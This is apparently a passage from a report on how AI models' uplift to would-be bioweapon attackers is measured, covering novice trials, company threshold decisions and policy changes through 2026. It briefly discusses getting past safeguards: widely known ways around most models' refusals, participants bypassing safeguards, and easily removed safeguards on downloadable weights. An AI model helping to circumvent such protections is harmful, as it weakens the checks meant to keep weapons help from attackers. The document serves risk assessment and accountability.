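A study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that provides data and testing to AI developers, found much more uplift on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems. Some could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Opus 4. Others had only the internet. Participants had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest task.

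Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the uplift ratio as Anthropic calculates it was about 3.5. That is between Anthropic's marks of 2.8 and 5, although Anthropic did not design them for this kind of test.

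On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while the virologists in SecureBio's baseline scored about 22%. Three other benchmarks had expert scores, and novices with models also beat the experts on two of them.

In the study, ten people without a scientific background answered all the short questions, alternating between working with models and without them. Ten people are too few to represent novices in general, even though they answered many questions. Another 47 people with scientific or technical training did the coding and design tasks, usually one each.

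The one exception among the eight benchmarks was SecureBio's long-form virology task, on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. It was the longest task and one of the closest to making a virus. Zhang and colleagues suspect that novices did no better with models because every participant had been given the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. If they are right, part of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source. The result is uncertain because only about 15 people did the task, the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

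Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence against the safeguards than it sounds, because the participants were answering biology test questions, many of which a legitimate researcher might ask, rather than seeking help with an attack.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a very small laboratory trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no experience of such work tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use an older model, OpenAI's o1. The procedure took three days, and everyone was allowed two attempts.

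Three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with o1 and three without it had finished, and a chemical test then confirmed the right protein for three people with o1 and two without. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. With only five people in each group, a difference of one person is almost no help in estimating the size of the effect, and Romero-Severson and colleagues present the work as a test of method.

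The study's observations are more useful than its counts. An earlier version used a model with visual input and spoken output, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away with o1, but some users complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task in their pilot was too easy, because most people in the control group could complete it, and they recommended tasks that hardly anyone could do without AI. The core sequence in the Active Site trial was nearly that hard, and too few participants completed it for the trial to measure a moderate effect. A very hard task works well only if the model helps a lot. To detect a smaller benefit, researchers need either more people or a task that perhaps a third to a half of the control group can finish.

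### Why planning, computer work and bench work gave different results

By mid-2025, models clearly helped people with written work, although RAND's 2024 planning exercise had found no significant uplift from older models. The laboratory evidence was much less clear.

| Study | Type of work | Without a model | With a model | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Writing a plan | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
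| Zhang and colleagues | Computer-based problems | About 5% | About 17% | About 3.5 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Simple bench procedure, two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Hong and colleagues | Three demanding bench tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

One reason is that a person can hand in a model's written answer almost unchanged. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In a laboratory, someone still has to understand the model's answer and carry it out.

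Written tests also give partial credit. A plan can earn most of the marks despite a fatal mistake, as in Anthropic's trial, and a benchmark score averages over many separate questions. But a person who makes one serious mistake while assembling DNA may end up with no usable product. A model that improves most of the steps can therefore raise a written score a great deal without increasing the amount of lab work that people complete.

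People doing laboratory work also find out when they are wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that novices without models hardly improved as they spent longer on a question, perhaps because nothing showed them their mistakes. Active Site's control group had eight weeks in which they could see that their cells had died, look for the cause and try again. This may have allowed some of them to catch up with the model group. That would fit the result for growing cells, where people with models succeeded more often and took less time.

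Some kinds of help are also easier to give on video than in writing. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

The results for individual tasks do not fit the view that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, although these explanations do. Growing cells depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the control group managed it, and models seemed to help most with this task. Assembling DNA involves more design work that can be done on a computer, but fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded, and the models did not make people more likely to finish.

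The likely reason is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner but were no quicker to order the right things. SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models were frequently wrong and that tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier.

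The trial's result may become outdated as models improve, because poor manual skill was not the novices' only problem. To the extent that wrong answers also held them back, a more accurate model could help them considerably without any change in their manual skill.

### Slow trials and fast releases

Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, drew lessons from it in a post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The main lesson was that such trials are too slow for commercial releases. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, whereas the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was running.

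Money was less of an obstacle. Righetti puts the cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT benchmark and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Models tend to outperform experts on a new benchmark within months, which makes it much less useful. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing another model adds fairly little to the cost once the participants are in place. Righetti thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise such trials.

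He proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies apply to every release. If a trial turned out badly, the company would strengthen the model's safeguards. This works for a model that stays on the company's own servers, but not for one that people have already downloaded. Even when it works, it means accepting some extra risk for a few months.

Righetti also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good safeguards take months to develop and they improve with use. This supports the approach Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2025. If Anthropic had waited for the Active Site results before adding stronger protections to Opus 4, the model would have been available without them for nine months. Nobody could have known in May 2025 that the results would be somewhat reassuring about bench work.

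Trials can also underestimate what a model makes possible. Participants may be slow to learn how to use it. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped to explain a failed experiment. But using the models more might not have improved their results, because neither heavier use nor more uploaded images predicted success at growing cells. Outside developers may also build tools that make a model more useful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that software for planning and using other tools can make a system more capable than the model alone.

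The trial also does not cover people who already have laboratory training. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more than uplift to novices. Righetti agrees that trials with experts are essential and wants researchers to start piloting them now. These trials will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

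### Repeating the trial with newer models

Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial as models improve, but a repeat of the same size would have the same weakness. If 6.6% of the control group succeeded again, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

Before releasing its downloadable model Beam in 2026, Reflection AI ran a small trial in which novices only wrote plans. The trial compared Beam with another company's model, Kimi K3, so it shows whether Beam would add to the risk from models already available, but not how much uplift either model gives over the internet alone. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

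The forecasters did not expect much change. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If the control group's success rate stayed the same, about 18% of people with models would have to succeed to reach an uplift ratio of 2.8. But the forecasters made those predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that 2026 models give more accurate advice than the ones in the trial, including on the DNA task where the earlier models had failed. Forecasters had also badly underestimated how soon models would match virologists on VCT, so a prediction of slow progress deserves some caution.

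## How consistently the thresholds were applied across models, companies and time

The trials with novices came too late to inform the 2025 classifications, but readers can still compare the classifications with one another. If the classifications reflected what the models could do, models with similar abilities should have received similar ratings.

### o3 and ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI rated o3 below High in April 2025 and treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July, although the two had similar scores on most of OpenAI's biology tests. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI never explained why it thought o3 gave no meaningful uplift, even though o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own fields. Ho and Berg noticed that the biology section of o3's system card was substantially shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini.

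OpenAI's argument that small gains add up partly justifies giving different ratings to models with similar scores. The last model below a fixed threshold and the first model above it may be almost equally capable, so similar scores do not prove that OpenAI rated either model wrongly.

But the argument works less well for a precautionary classification, which depends on doubt about where the threshold lies. Suppose o3 scores 50 on some scale, ChatGPT Agent scores 52, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60. The chance that a model has crossed the threshold is then 50% for o3 and 60% for ChatGPT Agent. If the possible harm is severe, both figures are high enough to justify precaution. A company would treat the two models differently only if its cutoff for taking precautions happened to fall between 50% and 60%.

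OpenAI could point out that ChatGPT Agent was better at finding and combining sources, which might justify a higher rating for the agent. That does not explain why GPT-5, which hardly improved on o3, received the same High treatment three weeks later.

A simpler explanation for the whole sequence is that OpenAI became more cautious between April and July, as its safeguards improved. If it had rated o3 High, it would have had to show that o3's safeguards were strong enough before releasing it. OpenAI did not give this explanation, so it is an inference, but a change in caution fits the published scores better than a jump in capability does. If o3 should also have been rated High, people used it for three months under safeguards that OpenAI had not had to show were strong enough.

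### Eight developers

The differences between companies were larger. By June 2025, Ho and Berg could find no published biology tests from four of the eight developers they examined.

| Developer | Models | Biology tests described publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Ten |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Five, mostly multiple choice |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | Four |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Some testing reported, with almost no detail |
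| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek | All | None |

A company can run tests without publishing them, so the last row does not show that these four ran none. In a draft policy, xAI wrote that it had "examined utilizing" four biology tests but did not say whether it had run them.

Ho and Berg found Google DeepMind's corresponding level similar to CBRN-3 and High, so different thresholds do not explain the different ratings, though differences between the companies' tests might explain more. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, yet OpenAI rated it below High five weeks before Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. Nobody knows how well people would have planned with o4-mini in Anthropic's trial, because companies rarely run their private tests on rivals' models. Government institutes and research groups do compare models from several companies,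 but they publish less often and sometimes leave out the models' names.

The number of precautionary classifications is therefore a poor guide to which companies had the most dangerous models. Anthropic published the most tests of the eight developers, and its policy required it to act when the results were unclear. This made it the most likely to announce a precaution, even if several rivals had equally capable models.

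### What one company's precaution achieves

An attacker who knows that one model is well protected can try another, so how much the protection helps depends on how much better the protected model is than the alternatives.

Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success alone, 2% with the best unprotected model and 3% with a stronger model. Perfect protections on the stronger model would remove only half of the danger that AI adds, because the novice could still use the unprotected model. If the unprotected model also gave a 3% chance, the protections would hinder only people who did not switch to it.

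Switching to another model was a realistic option in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, scored within one percentage point of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the biology questions in WMDP, although those scores are weak evidence of how well a model can help with laboratory work. Safeguards on a downloadable model are also easy to remove. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that further training could remove them, so a company that released its model's weights might be unable to pass the tests that ASL-3 requires.

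Models that stay on a company's servers also differ in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says there are widely known ways around the refusals of most current models, unless the developer also uses automated classifiers like Anthropic's. The report separately assesses how much risk Anthropic's models add to that from other developers' models, and how much risk the world would face if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. Anthropic called both "very low but not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons. The second assessment is hypothetical, and the actual danger depends on what other developers do.

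In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that catastrophic risks from other companies' language models would not make such risks acceptable in its own. By March 2025, the policy also contained an exception. If a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protections and seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The arithmetic makes sense, but if every company adopted the exception, one careless developer could give all the others a reason to weaken their safeguards. Anthropic did not use the exception for Opus 4.

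Precaution can also influence other companies and governments. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade them to act. When it revised its policy in February 2026, it concluded that this had mostly failed, because its uncertainty about whether its models were dangerous made for "a weak external case".

Anthropic's example may have influenced other companies more than the evidence on biological risk did. Anthropic reported that it had applied ASL-3 at reasonable cost and that some other companies had introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. OpenAI's first High classification came two months after Anthropic's decision, but the timing alone does not show that Anthropic's decision led to OpenAI's.

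### The dropped promise on ASL-4

In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused the company of abandoning a commitment in its 2023 policy to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Elsewhere in that policy, Anthropic was more precise: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". This would have required Anthropic to decide which warning signs to look for at ASL-4 before it built an ASL-3 model.

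In the changelog for version 2.1 of its policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it developed ASL-N models (N is the number of the safety level). It explained that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections.

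An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which applied ASL levels to protections instead of models. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require protections beyond ASL-3. The policy did include such a threshold, CBRN-4, and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against it before release. But the original promise also covered the tests, which the new policy did not set out. The policy in force at the release also left the ASL-4 protections for a later update.

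Some readers offered another defence, that a precautionary release is not a formal crossing, so the promise never came due. The 2023 text gives this some support, because it defines an ASL-3 model by what the model can do. But it sets the deadline at the point where "ASL-3 evaluations are triggered", which describes a warning from tests rather than a proven capability. Opus 4 had passed one of Anthropic's own rule-in marks, on a long virology task. The defence would also let a company postpone the promise indefinitely by never reaching a firm conclusion.

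Anthropic did not need that defence. It had removed the promise seven weeks before the release, so it broke no rule in force at the time. The stronger criticism is that it weakened a public commitment shortly before the commitment would have mattered. Lovely's word "quietly" is partly fair. The changelog records the decision plainly, but on its web page listing the policy's versions, Anthropic describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

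The test for releasing an ASL-3 model had also changed. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to deploy one until thorough red-teaming "finds no risk of catastrophe". By May 2025 it required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm. The newer test is more realistic, since red-teaming cannot show that there is no risk, but it is easier to pass.

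Anthropic objected to the suggestion that it could change the policy whenever it liked. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold the company accountable. This process makes casual changes less likely, but regulators have no say in it, and Obsolete notes that Anthropic would lose little except its reputation if it broke the policy.

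### The late change to ASL-3 security

Anthropic made another change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4. It narrowed the list of people from whom ASL-3 security must protect a model's weights. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version also excluded any employee who had access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access to those systems, but Anthropic still had to guard against its other employees.

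Critics doubted that this was a "minor revision", as Anthropic called it. Outsiders do not know how many employees have such access, and it could be a large share of the technical staff. ASL-3 still requires strong protection against criminal hackers, who often break in through an employee's account. It is hard to see how a company could provide that protection while leaving out the employees whose accounts would be most useful to steal.

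The timing also raised the question of whether Anthropic had met the old standard, because the change seems unnecessary if it had. There are innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic may have met the old standard through temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. The public documents don't show whether it met the standard. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its procedures. In 2024 Anthropic published several of its own lapses, including a round of tests that it finished three days late, so it has been willing to disclose at least small failures.

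Anthropic argued that theft of model weights contributes little to the danger CBRN-3 describes. That argument is reasonable for a lone novice, who is unlikely to recruit someone inside an AI company. It is less convincing if a more capable thief takes the weights for commercial or political reasons and the weights then spread to people who want to cause harm.

### What became of the 2025 judgements

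Anthropic had said that it might remove the protections from Opus 4 if further study showed that the model was below the threshold. Nine months later, it had not found this, and it wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it still had "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed by Opus 4" and its more advanced models. Anthropic was uncertain because it did not know enough about attackers' skills, experts disagreed about tacit knowledge, and its tests used safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

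Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity", in which its quick tests could neither rule the risk out nor in. It had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but found those results ambiguous too, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

Meanwhile, Anthropic required ASL-3 for any later model whose general ability, judged from automated tests, was similar to or greater than that of Opus 4. It reserved the expensive planning trial for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. This avoided trials that would not change the decision, but it also meant that Anthropic stopped measuring uplift in its strongest models. The risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, repeats the ratio of 2.53 from the Opus 4 trial. The later ASL-3 classifications therefore do not help show whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

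The report also presents Anthropic's marks differently from the Opus 4 system card.

| Test | Marks in May 2025 | "ASL-3 threshold" in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8, significant risk from 5 | 2.8 |
| Long-form virology | Rule out below 0.5, rule in above 0.8 | 0.8 |

Anthropic kept the lower mark for the planning trial and the upper mark for the virology tasks. On the new marks, Opus 4 falls short in the planning trial but passes the first virology task, where it scored 0.83. The virology change matters more for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic kept under ASL-2. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on the first task, just below the new mark but far above the 2025 mark for ruling a model out, so this score alone would not have cleared it under the old system. Anthropic may have had good evidence from other tests that the model was safe enough.

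Some earlier reasons for reassurance also no longer applied to stronger models. Opus 4 had scored below the human level on one of the four LAB-Bench tests, but Opus 4.6 scored above it on all four. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz argued that if a model passes every test for a capability, the company should either presume the model has it or admit that better tests were needed. Mowshowitz still thought ASL-3 was the right level for Opus 4.6, but warned that Anthropic's process was breaking down.

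Anthropic also changed its policy in February 2026, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argued that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments a company would not follow, but warned that rivals might use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

By June 2026, Anthropic was using CB-1 for capabilities related to known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 for those related to novel ones. CB-1 covers much the same danger as CBRN-3 did, without radiological and nuclear weapons. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and in July it did the same for Claude Opus 5. The wording became firmer on 1 September, when Anthropic wrote of Claude Mythos 5.1 that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", which describes the model itself and not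 just the protections around it. Also in September, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching CB-1.

Anthropic has come closest to announcing a crossing with its judgement on Mythos 5.1, but that model is much stronger than Opus 4 and was released more than 15 months later, so the judgement does not show that Opus 4 had the same capabilities. OpenAI's later account of ChatGPT Agent is no more definite than its original one. Epoch AI thought GPT-5.2 had met the definition of High, but that was an outside opinion about a later model.

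The main uncertainty is now about the higher threshold. Anthropic revised it in May 2026, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that the new version was strictly harder to reach. The old wording referred to significantly helping threat actors, while the new wording requires a model to substitute for scarce, world-leading human expertise. Mowshowitz also objected that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card, although it called it a revision in the policy.

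In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the threshold's old wording, that sounds close to a crossing, though that wording also required the weapons to be novel, and significant help with part of the work might not have been enough. Anthropic had applied stronger protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out a crossing. It was again less sure about Mythos 5 than about earlier models, but this time it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

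Outsiders have had trouble checking these later judgements. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's CB-2 conclusion depended mostly on people who questioned the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance lacking. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

In November 2026 Anthropic again judged that its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic now offers the same underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos 5.2.
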